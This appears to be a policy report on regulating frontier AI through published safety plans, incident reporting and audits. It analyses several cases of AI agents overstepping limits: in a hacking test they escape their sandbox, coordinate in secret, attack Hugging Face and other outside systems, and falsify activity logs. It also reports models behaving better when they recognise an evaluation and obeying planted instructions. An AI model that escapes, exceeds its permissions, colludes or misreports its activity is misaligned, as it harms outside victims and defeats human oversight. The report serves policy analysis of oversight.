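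Publication rules may change little, because companies can write down what they would have done anyway. When Anthropic endorsed SB 53, it said the act would formalise practices that it and many other frontier companies already followed. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, says the act's minimum is little more than that a company adopt a plan of its choice, be honest about it and not violate it. A company that fears lawsuits may also replace precise promises with vague ones, making its published plan less informative than its earlier voluntary one.

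The evidence suggests that publishing these documents has a modest effect. Publication can embarrass a company and help its safety staff argue their case internally, but Anthropic's rewrite shows that competition can outweigh both. The law probably makes the most difference at developers that had no serious plan before, and for specific promises that outsiders can check. A promise to run a named test before release is much more useful than a promise to take appropriate precautions.

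### The five questions applied to published plans

SB 53's requirement to have a safety framework applies before a model is released and covers internal use, but its revenue threshold can exclude a well-funded laboratory with few sales. The transparency report comes later, and developers can publish it on the day of release, when it is too late for readers to influence the decision to release the model.

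The duty to publish changes what companies write down and makes it riskier for them to ignore what they wrote. Whether it changes how they build models depends on how specific their promises are. Journalists, watchdog groups and employees do most of the checking, because California does not yet require an independent audit of compliance. They can compare published documents, but they cannot see whether a safeguard works or whether a redacted passage hides a serious problem.

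These rules are weakest at getting problems corrected in time. Like New York's act, SB 53 only penalizes a company for breaking its plan, and it doesn't let officials reject a weak plan or delay a release until the company improves the plan. The FRONTIER Act would let a court order a company to follow its framework, and federal minimum requirements could make that framework worth following. The European Commission can already demand better safeguards, but it has to discover the problem early enough to use that power.

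## Reporting incidents to the authorities

A regulator can order better safeguards in time only if it learns that existing ones have failed. Frontier AI laws therefore require developers to report certain events, which American laws call critical safety incidents and the EU AI Act calls serious incidents. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 was the first major test of these duties, and California officials concluded that their state's law did not require OpenAI to report it.

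### What a reporting duty needs

Drafters start by defining which events a developer must report. They also set a deadline and decide whether to count it from when the incident happens, when the developer discovers it, or when a careful developer would have discovered it. The law must name a recipient, preferably one whose staff can understand the report, and list what the report must contain. Some authority also needs the power to demand logs and question employees, because a company's first account of an accident is often incomplete.

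| Rule | Trigger | Clock | Recipient | Required contents | Power to investigate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Theft of weights or loss of control that kills or injures; harm from a catastrophic risk; some deception of the developer | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Office of Emergency Services; for the 24-hour notice, police or another suitable authority | Date, why the event qualifies, short description, whether it involved internal use | None for the office; the Attorney General has general powers |
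| RAISE Act | Same | 72 hours | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Much the same | The Attorney General's general powers |
| EU AI Act and Code | Death; serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; under the Code, also serious cybersecurity breaches | Act: without undue delay. Code: 2 to 15 days | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Code: chain of events, harm, model involved, response, root cause | The AI Office can demand documents and test the model |
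| FRONTIER Act | Unauthorised access to weights; loss of control; harm from a catastrophic risk; some deception. Trahan's revisions: near misses, deception, and incidents the developer should have known of | 72 hours | Under Secretary of Commerce; state attorneys general can opt in | Date, why the event qualifies, whether it involved internal use; regulations may add more | None specific to incidents |
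| AI Incident Reporting Act | Attempts to evade oversight or resist shutdown; access to weights; certain dangerous capabilities | 7 days from discovery | Secretary of Commerce | Initial report, then supplements | None in the sponsor's summary |

The EU Code's reporting deadline depends on the harm. Signatories have two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. A shorter deadline for a breach than for a death makes sense because a breach can spread to other victims while the company writes its report.

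SB 53's 24-hour deadline is weaker than it looks because it applies only to an event that is already a critical safety incident, and loss of control becomes one only when it has killed or injured somebody. If a model escapes and is about to disable a hospital's computers, the act may not require the developer to warn anyone until a patient is harmed, unless the model also deceived the developer while escaping.

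The FRONTIER Act drops the injury condition for both stolen weights and loss of control. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, large developers would also have to report catastrophic risks from their models, including from internal use, so some reports could arrive before anything had gone wrong. Trahan's November revisions add near misses, events that could have caused serious harm but did not.

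PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026) reports that Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Incident Reporting Act on 25 June 2026. This was about two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. His announcement, printed in Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence*, says that the Department of Commerce would choose which models to cover by capability. The department would have to notify congressional leaders of the most serious incidents within 48 hours. Developers would also report certain abilities, such as helping to attack critical infrastructure or speeding up the development of more powerful AI. Developers often discover such abilities in planned tests, so many of these reports would repeat what a good transparency report already contains.

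### The attack on Hugging Face

In the summer of 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack. To see their full ability, it had switched off the safeguards that normally make them refuse. It ran the models in an isolated environment, but they escaped onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI said the models had reasoned that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. OpenAI had instructed them to hack, but not to attack another company.

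Two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, published an investigation on 26 August. METR found that about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work in isolation had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 joined the attack. Agents also faked parts of their activity logs, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test's scoring software worked, rather than to steal the answers.

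The attack took place from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face detected and stopped it, then disclosed it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI connected the attack to its own test on 20 July and said so publicly the next day. The victim therefore knew about the attack roughly a week before the developer knew its agents had caused it.

OpenAI may have had earlier warnings. Mission Local reports that the company acknowledged detecting irregular activity in May, but OpenAI let outside investigators examine only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July. The investigators also agreed not to assess its safeguards or response, so their report cannot establish when OpenAI should have known.

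### Which words kept it out of SB 53

At a California Assembly hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services said that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report. SB 53 has four reporting triggers, and the attack met parts of several.

The trigger for model weights requires unauthorised access to them, or their modification or theft, and a resulting death or injury. The public accounts of the attack describe neither. (The act's chapter on whistleblowers uses a broader version of this trigger that also counts property damage, but the reporting duty does not.)

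The loss-of-control trigger fits the events much better, since the models left the environment OpenAI had confined them to and attacked somebody else. OpenAI would have had to report the attack if SB 53 covered every loss of control, but it covers only those "causing death or bodily injury", and nobody was hurt.

The attack does not count as harm from a catastrophic risk, although it involved two of the routes to catastrophe that the act lists, an unsupervised cyberattack and evasion of the developer's control. Without casualties, it would have needed to cause more than $1 billion in property damage, and the known damage to Hugging Face is far below that.

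The state's conclusion is most open to challenge on the deception trigger, which covers a model that uses "deceptive techniques against the frontier developer" to get around the developer's controls or monitoring. Agents that communicate secretly and falsify their logs seem to fit. The clause excludes deception only during "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior", and OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking, not to find out whether agents would deceive OpenAI. KQED read the exclusion more broadly, as covering the kind of test that OpenAI was running.

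The deception must also demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk", and the act gives no test for this. An official could argue that a break-in with no casualties and limited damage does not meet the requirement. It seems at least as reasonable to argue that hundreds of agents working together against an outside company, while hiding their actions from their developer, show a clear increase in risk. Snow spoke 16 days before METR and Redwood published their findings, so he may not have known about the faked logs. In a statement to Mission Local, the office said that the act is not meant to make AI developers report every security breach to the state.

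SB 1047, which California's legislature passed and Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, had broader wording. It would have given developers 72 hours to report a model that acted on its own in ways no user had requested, if this demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, told Mission Local that he believes SB 1047 would have covered the attack. He is probably right, although OpenAI could still have disputed whether the risk had increased. The first version of New York's RAISE Act had a similar reporting requirement, which the legislature dropped when it adopted California's definitions.

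### The same attack under the other rules

If the clock starts on 20 July, when OpenAI connected the attack to its test, the rules compare as follows:

| Rule | Does the attack trigger it? | Latest date for a report |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | No, according to the state; arguably yes, because of the deception | 4 August |
| RAISE Act, had it been in force | Same wording, so the same dispute | 23 July |
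| EU Code | Yes, as a serious cybersecurity breach, if the AI Act covers the test | 25 July |
| FRONTIER Act | Yes, as loss of control | 23 July |
| AI Incident Reporting Act | Yes, if Commerce had designated the models | 27 July |

New York's deadline is 12 days shorter than California's, but this makes no difference if the attack triggers neither law. The FRONTIER Act would do better, though it should define loss of control. OpenAI had clearly lost control of its agents once they were attacking another company, but the bill doesn't make clear whether a developer must also report an agent that escapes its test environment but stays inside the developer's own network.

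No deadline in the table would have protected Hugging Face, which had already stopped the attack, but an early report could have helped other companies look for similar intrusions. SB 53 requires a developer to tell the state, but not the victim. A legislature could fix this with one sentence requiring developers to warn anyone whose systems their models have entered.

### Whether the EU Act covers models in testing

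OpenAI reported the attack to the EU's AI Office. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argues that the AI Act required this but may not require reports of future incidents. The Act exempts research, testing and development on a model before it reaches the market. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that lawyers think this exemption covers tests like OpenAI's.

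A Commission official quoted by Punto Informatico said that the Commission will not apply the rules during the test phase. If a model gets out of the test environment and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face, the Act applies. According to Punto Informatico, this broad interpretation could lead to the first legal disputes between the Commission and the companies.

The Commission's position is sensible, since an agent attacking a real company is no longer just taking a test. The Act's text also partly supports it, because the exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions. OpenAI described only the more capable of its two models as pre-release, so the exemption may not cover the other, GPT-5.6 Sol. But OpenAI never intended to test its models in the real world, and a company can fairly object to legal duties that depend on an accident.

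Even if the Commission wins, its interpretation leaves a gap. The Act would not apply when a developer catches an agent one step before it reaches the internet, although the developer has learned something a regulator ought to know. The duty to monitor would also begin only after the escape that monitoring should have prevented.

By October the AI Office had used its powers to formally ask the providers of the most advanced models about their security, their use of outside evaluators and how they monitor models in use. According to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), the Commission is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that hacked outside organisations. Both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but Constantin reports that the AI Office judged these insufficient.

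In November the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, explained them to reporters in Lisbon, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*. Both companies had reported incidents, but the Commission still lacked an overall view. It wanted to know how many incidents had occurred, how many were in Europe, and which models had caused them. Virkkunen said that companies are sometimes unaware of what their own agents are doing, and that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press.

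California could not have compiled such a list from its incident reports, because SB 53 gives the state's emergency office no power to ask follow-up questions. The state's Attorney General had to open a separate investigation and serve a subpoena.

### The Medicare portal and the clock

On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent gained access to a portal for Medicare, the federal health insurance programme for older Americans. OpenAI knew about it in August and told the government on 10 September, 84 days after the incident. Assuming each rule would cover the incident, the case shows how much a reporting deadline can shorten such a delay.

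OpenAI took between 10 and 40 days to tell the government, depending on when in August it found out. A deadline of 72 hours or seven days would have required an earlier report in either case. SB 53's 15-day deadline would have done so only if OpenAI knew before 26 August. The act counts the 15 days from discovery, although an analysis by the California Assembly describes them as running from the incident, which would have put the deadline at 3 July.

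The rest of the delay, between 44 and 74 days and more than half of the total, came before OpenAI knew of the incident. A deadline that starts at discovery cannot shorten this period. Trahan's proposal to include incidents that a developer should have known about is the only one in the table aimed at this problem. Under such a rule, the government could ask whether OpenAI's logs showed the access in June and whether a careful company would have read them.

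That standard can be unfair to developers. Some earlier warning almost always looks obvious after an accident, but a developer that runs millions of tests cannot investigate every odd line in a log. A regulator could make the rule fairer by listing in advance the signals that a developer must check within a day or two, such as an agent connecting to an outside system that its task did not require.

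### Other incidents in 2026

Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had broken into three organisations during misconfigured tests going back to April, and it reported a fourth incident in September. In May, OpenAI agents hijacked a German website. Mission Local reports that the public learned of this only months later, from Reuters. KQED reports that another OpenAI model escaped its test environment and posted to GitHub, a code-sharing site. OpenAI paused that model and disclosed the escape a day before taking responsibility for the Hugging Face attack.

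Meta has disclosed that its agents gained unauthorised access to outside systems. According to Punto Informatico, Virkkunen said in October that Google DeepMind and independent organisations that test models were also among those that had lost control of agents. The targets included companies and websites in Europe, Australia and the United States.

When KQED asked in July how often such failures happen, OpenAI and Anthropic were the only frontier developers that had disclosed any. That made them look worse than their rivals, although Meta and Google turned out to have had incidents too. A duty to report a broad range of incidents would apply to every developer, so no company would suffer for being more open than its competitors.

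### What aviation does differently

Aviation separates the people who collect reports from those who investigate and those who punish. NASA, the American space agency, has run a confidential reporting system for pilots, air traffic controllers and others since 1976. Its staff remove identifying details, then publish what they learn. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which writes and enforces the safety rules, generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reported it to NASA within ten days. Crimes and accidents do not qualify. A pilot who nearly lands on the wrong runway therefore has good reason to report the mistake, even if nobody else noticed.

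Airlines must immediately notify the National Transportation Safety Board of accidents and of certain dangerous failures, such as a fire in flight or a flight control malfunction, even if nobody is hurt. The board, which is independent of the FAA, can subpoena records and witnesses. It publishes the probable cause and recommends changes, but it doesn't fine anyone. US law also keeps its reports out of lawsuits for damages, which makes companies less afraid to cooperate.

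Frontier laws contain only parts of this system. SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act each provide a confidential channel that members of the public can also use, but neither guarantees lenient treatment for a developer that reports a near miss. Neither law creates an independent investigator. METR and Redwood did some of that work in the Hugging Face case, but only because OpenAI let them.

The United States briefly had a similar investigator for computer security. President Biden ordered the creation of the Cyber Safety Review Board, which began work in 2022 and published a critical report in 2024 on how attackers had broken into Microsoft's email service. The board had no power to compel evidence. In January 2025 the Trump administration dismissed its members while they were investigating a major attack on American telephone companies. The aviation board has lasted since the 1960s, largely because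 Congress established it by statute. An investigator for AI incidents would also need to be established by statute, and would need the power to issue subpoenas.

The comparison has limits. Thousands of airlines and pilots make similar mistakes in similar aircraft, so one report can help many others and its author can stay anonymous. There are only a handful of frontier developers, so readers would often guess which company a report described. Aircraft also carry flight recorders built to survive a crash, whereas the records of an AI incident are kept by the developer. OpenAI's agents falsified some of their records. A reporting law for AI should therefore require developers to keep logs that their agents cannot alter and preserve them after an incident.

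### Too many reports, or too few

A broad reporting trigger could produce more reports than the regulator can handle. Suppose five developers each run a million agent tests a month, and an agent tries to get around a control in one test in 10,000. If every attempt counts as a near miss, the regulator receives 500 reports a month. If each report takes two working days to read, the regulator would need about 50 analysts just to read them, and they might overlook a serious one.

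Legislators can avoid this without going back to a threshold based on deaths. Developers should have to file a full report within 72 hours whenever an agent enters somebody else's system, whatever the damage. For attempts that the developer contained, a monthly count and the number of tests would usually be enough. A developer with 40 attempts in ten million tests has a lower rate than one with ten in a million, so without the number of tests, the more careful company could look worse. These counts would also have given Virkkunen much of the overview she had to ask for.

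Secrecy is harder to get right. SB 53 exempts incident reports and summaries of internal use from California's public records law. Companies write more candidly when they do not expect their reports to be made public. The state may share reports with other agencies and the federal government. According to PolicyRisk, a site that summarises legislation, the FRONTIER Act would similarly exempt outside assessors' reports on developers from the Freedom of Information Act.

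But other developers may be making the same mistake, and they can't learn of it from confidential reports. Anthropic's misconfigured tests went back to April. If the company had noticed the break-ins in the spring and a regulator had passed on the lesson without naming anyone, OpenAI would have had two months to check its own tests before the attack on Hugging Face. Regulators could send such warnings within days and publish a fuller account once the developer has fixed the weakness.

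California will publish much less. State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code* requires the emergency office to send the legislature an anonymised summary of the incidents it has reviewed, with the first due on 1 January 2027. That summary may contain little or nothing, since the state decided that the year's best-known incident did not qualify. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53. An empty summary would not settle this, because it could mean that nothing reportable had happened, that developers had not noticed incidents, or that they had noticed them and not reported them.

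The reporting duty can also discourage developers from looking for incidents. If the deadline runs from the discovery of an incident, a company that monitors its agents closely has to report more incidents than one whose poor logs keep it from discovering them. Leniency for prompt reports would reduce this incentive, and so would the monitoring duty that OpenAI has asked California to adopt. A should-have-known standard would hold companies responsible for failing to report incidents that adequate monitoring would have found.

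Developers might also respond to a broad trigger by training their models to produce fewer reportable events. This could be an improvement, but developers can only train against misbehaviour they detect. A model might learn to stay out of other companies' computers, or to enter them only when nobody is watching, and reports would fall either way. A fall in reported incidents is therefore weak evidence of safety unless somebody independent has tested how much misbehaviour the monitoring misses.

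### The five questions applied to incident reports

Reporting duties cover more companies than safety frameworks do. SB 53 requires every frontier developer to report incidents, whatever its revenue, although it penalises only large developers for failing to do so. Independent testers and businesses that run their own agents on a frontier model have no such duty, so the developer may never hear of an incident at one of them. Requiring customers and testers to inform the developer would close most of this gap.

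The duty to report applies only after something has happened. For a sudden catastrophe, such as the release of a pathogen, a report within 15 days or even 72 hours comes too late. Reporting is more useful when small failures come before large ones, as the incidents of 2026 suggest they do in autonomous hacking. Agents had been breaking out of tests for months before July. A regulator that had known about the earlier cases could have asked every developer to check its test environments.

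The effect of a reporting duty inside a company depends mostly on which events trigger it. A developer has little reason to build better monitoring for events it doesn't have to report, and SB 53 doesn't require reports of most events without casualties. At present, journalists, victims and outside researchers discover what developers do not report. The EU's AI Office can check a developer's account by demanding documents and testing the model, which gives it a clear advantage over California's emergency office.

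A report leads to correction only if the recipient can act on it or must pass it to somebody who can. The emergency office can forward a report but cannot order a developer to stop a test. Under the FRONTIER Act, incident reports would go to the Under Secretary, who would not have to forward them to the Secretary of Commerce, the official with the power to suspend a model. Only the independent verification organizations that assess very large developers (perhaps five companies) would have to refer an imminent catastrophic risk to the Secretary, within 72 hours of identifying it. The bill should give the Under Secretary the same duty and deadline.

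## Audits and outside testing

Published plans and incident reports contain only what a developer noticed and chose to write down. Audits and outside tests let outsiders examine the developer's records or try its models. In early December 2026, no American law in force required either for frontier models, and much of the checking was voluntary.

### Three checks that share a name

People use "audit" for three kinds of work, which can lead to opposite conclusions about the same company. Suppose a developer promises in its safety framework to test how well each new model can guide a novice through making a pathogen, and to add safeguards to any model that scores above 80%.

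A compliance audit checks whether the developer ran the test and acted on the score. An adequacy assessment evaluates whether 80% is a sensible threshold and whether the safeguards would stop a determined person. A model test measures what the model can do. A company could pass its compliance audit every year with a test that reveals nothing, or fail over a small lapse, such as the round of tests Anthropic finished three days late in 2024.

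| Check | Access it needs |
|---|---|
| Compliance audit | Dated records, unredacted documents and interviews with staff, but usually not the model |
| Adequacy assessment | The same, plus internal test results, security arrangements, details of internal use and a way to repeat important tests |
| Model test | The unreleased model, preferably also without its safeguards, and enough computing time to run it thousands of times |

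Auditors rely heavily on records that the company made as events happened. *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI* (Germer, 2026) argues that without such records and independent verification, oversight begins too late. OpenAI's agents faked parts of their activity logs during the attack on Hugging Face, so an auditor of an AI company can't assume that even automatic records are accurate.

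### The state laws

Illinois was the first state to require independent audits of frontier developers, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) on 6 July 2026. From January 2028, developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must hire an auditor each year. The auditor checks whether the company's framework, transparency reports and summaries of internal use comply with the act, but does not check the company's incident reports. Developers must have a framework from the same day the audit requirement starts, so the first auditors will have little history to examine.

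The company must publish a redacted version of the auditor's report within 30 days, and even the Attorney General is entitled only to that version. Illinois would accept a federal audit in place of its own if the federal requirements were at least substantially equivalent, which weakens the complaint that companies would face multiple state audits. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* reports that OpenAI has endorsed the framework shared by the California, New York and Illinois laws as the basis for a national standard.

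California has passed laws about auditors but has so far not required anyone to hire them. Governor Newsom signed two such laws on 9 September 2026. The statute in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) requires a state agency to publish criteria for designating independent verification organizations by January 2028. It explicitly makes using one optional for developers. A developer might still want to use one, because a court hearing a lawsuit over harm may consider an audit done to a recognised standard, though the audit doesn't decide the case.

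The other law, AB 1405, creates a register of AI auditors with standards for independence, transparency and integrity, according to CIO Dive. The 2025 version of the bill also let the public report auditors' misconduct, and the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025) estimated its cost at $5 million to $10 million a year. SB 53 requires no audits, so the register will cover few audits of frontier developers unless the legislature adopts the compulsory independent testing in Newsom's November plan.

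### What the FRONTIER Act would add

The FRONTIER Act would require large frontier developers to have a yearly audit of whether they had followed their own frameworks. Very large developers (about five companies, *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* estimates) would also have to hire a licensed verification organization. This verifier would judge whether the company's plan, governance and safeguards, including those for internal use, reduce catastrophic risk to an acceptable level.

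Under the U.S. House of Representatives text, the verifier reports at least every six months. It sends each report to the Under Secretary of Commerce and the developer at the same time, so the developer cannot withhold unfavourable findings. The developer has 14 days to tell the verifier what it will do about any recommended corrections. The verifier then has seven days to give its opinion of that response, and the developer must forward the opinion to the Under Secretary within 30 days of the original report. If a verifier learns that an earlier favourable finding no longer holds, it must file a new report within seven days. The Under Secretary can also order an extra assessment at any time, for example after an incident.

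The bill requires developers to respond to the verifier but does not clearly require them to follow its advice. Developers face fines of up to $1 million a day for refusing access, missing deadlines or misrepresenting their response, but the list of violations does not include rejecting a recommended correction. Regulations could make some corrections compulsory, though the penalty for ignoring them is unclear. The list also seems to cite the wrong paragraph, because it includes the clause on state attorneys general, which places no duty on developers, and omits the next one, which requires them to keep records.

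The 72-hour deadline for referring an imminent catastrophic risk to the Secretary of Commerce starts only when the verifier determines that the risk exists, so a hesitant verifier can delay the referral. The government would have few tools to address a serious weakness that is not yet an emergency. Fathom (2026), a non-profit that developed the idea of licensed verifiers, supports the bill but wants it to let officials push companies to fix such weaknesses earlier. The California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) lists Fathom as the source of California's law.

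Verification would also take a long time to begin. If Congress passed the bill on 1 July 2027, the licensing rules would be due in late December. If the first licence took another three months, developers would have until March 2029 to retain a verifier, whose first report might not appear until that September. The AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), quoted in the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *What They're Saying*, wants Congress to leave state laws in place until their federal replacements are ready. Without that change, the bill could void Illinois's audits before any federal ones had begun.

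The *Trahan Obernolte AI Framework FAQ* (2026), from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, defends private verifiers as more agile than a federal regulator. The verifiers would still need a competent regulator to license them. The June draft gave that job to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body in the Commerce Department, and authorised $100 million a year for it, according to the Institute for Law & AI. The FRONTIER Act gives the job to a new Under Secretary. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* notes that the bill assigns this official a long list of duties but says little about the office.

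### Testing that already happens

The EU's Code of Practice has the most developed rules for outside tests of models. Signatories must have qualified independent evaluators test a model with systemic risk. They are exempt if the model is about as safe as one already assessed, or safer, or if they searched early and could not find a suitable evaluator. The Code gives 20 working days as an example of enough time for most tests. The exemption for failed searches is reasonable while there are so few evaluators, but it also lets the companies that most need testing go without it when they can't find one.

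Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and America's CAISI test models for their governments, often before release. Companies cooperate voluntarily, and neither institute can demand an unreleased model. The federal reviews of new frontier models that Trump ordered in June are also voluntary, ArcaMax reported. The institutes don't need permission to test models whose weights are published. In September 2025 CAISI reported that agents built on one of DeepSeek's models were on average 12 times as likely as agents built on leading American models to obey malicious instructions planted in the material they were working on.

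Repeated outside testing can check a company's claim that its safeguards have improved and find the weaknesses that remain. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) states that its staff found a way around the safeguards of every system they tested. Experts needed 10 minutes to find a general method of extracting help with biological misuse from one model, and more than seven hours for a model released six months later.

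Published outside tests appear to be rare. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examined 30 widely used agents and found no information about third-party testing for 23 of them. The index counts only what companies disclose, so some of the 23 may have had confidential tests.

In September 2026 the largest developers promised more. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to embedded third-party evaluators, who work inside the developer. OpenAI's Sam Altman pledged to match this. Embedded evaluators could see internal use and hurried decisions that a visitor would miss, but they might also grow reluctant to criticise people they work with every day. On 29 September Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord, unenforceable in court, that includes an external auditor, a board committee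 and internal controls. In Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), a working auditor argues that the accord needs rules for auditors, because otherwise careless ones will undercut careful ones. He has a commercial interest in such rules, but the history of auditing supports his argument.

| Instrument | Kind of check | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Compliance audit | Enacted; starts January 2028 |
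| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Standards for auditors and verifiers | Signed in September; SB 813's criteria due by January 2028 |
| FRONTIER Act | Compliance audit and adequacy assessment | Bill in Congress |
| EU Code of Practice | Model test | In operation for signatories |
| CAISI and AISI | Model test | In operation, voluntary |
| White House accord | External audit, with no detailed legal standard | Signed in September, voluntary |
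| Embedded evaluators | Depends on the access each company grants | Promised by Anthropic and OpenAI |

### Who chooses and pays

Illinois and the FRONTIER Act let the developer choose and pay its auditor, and California allows verifiers to accept payment from the developer. All three forbid fees that depend on the result. This removes the most direct financial incentive to favor the developer, but an auditor still has reason to please a company that could hire it again next year. That incentive would be especially strong for federal verifiers because they would have only five possible customers, and a firm that works for two of them could lose half its revenue if one left.

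The Foundation for American Innovation hopes that former engineers from the leading AI companies will work for the verifiers. These engineers have the necessary skills, but many may also own shares in their old employers. Illinois forbids the audit firm and the developer from having a financial interest in each other, but it only requires the auditor to list the conflicts of individual staff. Illinois should bar anyone with such shares from the audit team.

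In finance, companies already pay their own auditors. In 2000 the energy company Enron paid the accounting firm Arthur Andersen $25 million for its audit and $27 million for other services. Enron collapsed the next year after hiding its debts. Congress then banned auditors from selling most other services to the companies they audit and created a board to inspect audit firms. Companies still choose and pay their auditors, and in 2024 the board's inspectors found that auditors lacked enough evidence for their opinion in 39% of the audits reviewed. The inspectors pick many of the riskier audits, so the overall rate is probably lower.

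Product certification can fail for simpler reasons. The French company PIP filled breast implants with industrial silicone while the German certifier TÜV Rheinland approved its quality system. Between 1998 and 2008, TÜV made eight visits, all announced in advance, and did not examine PIP's business records or the implants. The Illinois act guarantees auditors the materials they reasonably need, but it does not mention surprise visits and lets developers restrict note-taking and copying.

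The best evidence for a different arrangement comes from an experiment with 473 factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, reported in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013) by Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues. Normally each factory hired its own pollution auditor. Those auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particles in the air, when the true figure was 59%. For a random half of the factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a common fund and had others repeat some of their measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report a false pass, and the factories reduced their pollution.

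Trahan's November outline would have the government assign verifiers to developers, and the Gujarat results are a strong argument for that. Developers should also pay into a common fund that covers the verifiers' fees, since a verifier paid directly by the company it checks still has a reason to please it. Gujarat's repeated measurements are harder to copy, because a second inspector can measure a chimney again but nobody has an instrument that measures the chance that a model causes a catastrophe. The FRONTIER Act lets the Under Secretary order an assessment to reproduce or validate a verifier's findings, which would at least expose sloppy work.

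The bill also protects licensed verifiers from lawsuits if a model they assessed causes a catastrophe. A victim could sue only over death or serious physical injury, and would need clear and convincing evidence of wilful misconduct. The argument is that no small firm could insure itself against a billion-dollar loss, so few would enter the market without protection. However, the protection also covers ordinary carelessness. Capping damages at, say, ten times the verifier's yearly fee would keep some of the incentive to be careful.

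A verifier can lose its licence if a model it approved turns out not to have been safe enough, unless it can show that it identified the problem and recommended an adequate correction. This encourages thoroughness, but it also gives verifiers a reason to recommend dozens of corrections in case one later matters.

### Whether tests can support the verdict

A verifier that chooses its methods well and resists pressure still has to draw conclusions from tests. To have a 95% chance of seeing a rare behaviour at least once, it needs about:

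number of tests = 3 ÷ probability of the behaviour in one test

If an agent attacks an outside system in one run out of 10,000, an evaluator needs about 30,000 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it happen at least once. At four hours each, those runs take 120,000 hours, so finishing within 20 days would require running 250 copies of the agent day and night. An evaluator with a few days of access and a small computing budget can find common failures but learn little about rare ones.

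The formula also assumes that the model behaves the same way in tests as in use. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham, Edkins and colleagues gave models 1,000 transcripts, some from tests and some from real use. Shown one of each, the best model would pick out the test about 83% of the time, against 92% for a human baseline. The models in that study are now old. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) found evidence that models take fewer hidden actions against their instructions when they recognise a test. More runs don't help if the model behaves better in all of them than it would in use. Evaluators can make tests more realistic, search the model's internal processing for signs that it has recognised a test, or study records of real use, which requires far more access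 than a login provides.

Tests also become less useful as models improve. Anthropic's quick tests of biological knowledge, for example, lost their value once its models could pass most of them. A model that breaks into a network during a test has shown that it can, but a test that finds no danger is much weaker evidence that a model is safe. A verifier has to rely on this weaker evidence to approve a model.

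In *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues propose stating openly how much confidence an audit deserves, on a scale of four levels. The lowest level relies on limited access over a few weeks, and the highest would hold up even if the company tried to deceive the auditors. They suggest the second level as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. A legislature could require every published report to state its level, so that readers would not mistake a brief review for a guarantee.

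Even perfect measurements would leave open how much risk is acceptable. The FRONTIER Act requires that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a model would bring benefits of $150 billion a year and could cause a catastrophe costing $10 trillion. The model passes if the yearly chance of catastrophe is 1%, an expected loss of $100 billion, and fails if it is 2%, an expected loss of $200 billion. No existing test can tell these probabilities apart, so a verifier's answer would depend mostly on its assumptions, and a developer free to choose its verifier could hire one whose assumptions favor the model.

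The standard also lets developers skip safeguards that are worth their cost. At 1%, the model in the example passes even if a $10 million safeguard would halve its risk, because its benefits already exceed its expected harm. The act should also require any safeguard that costs less than the harm it is likely to prevent. Verifiers could check this more reliably, since they would only have to estimate the effect of one change.

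### Security and cost

Developers object that every outsider with access to a model or knowledge of its vulnerabilities is another possible source of leaks. A stolen audit report could show attackers where the safeguards are weakest. The concern is legitimate, but most checks don't require the weights to leave the company. Auditors can read documents on the premises, and testers can send requests to a model that stays on the company's servers. The FRONTIER Act requires restrictions on a verifier to be narrowly tailored, and the verifier must disclose any that materially limited its work. Illinois has no similar disclosure rule, although its auditors must describe the information they reviewed.

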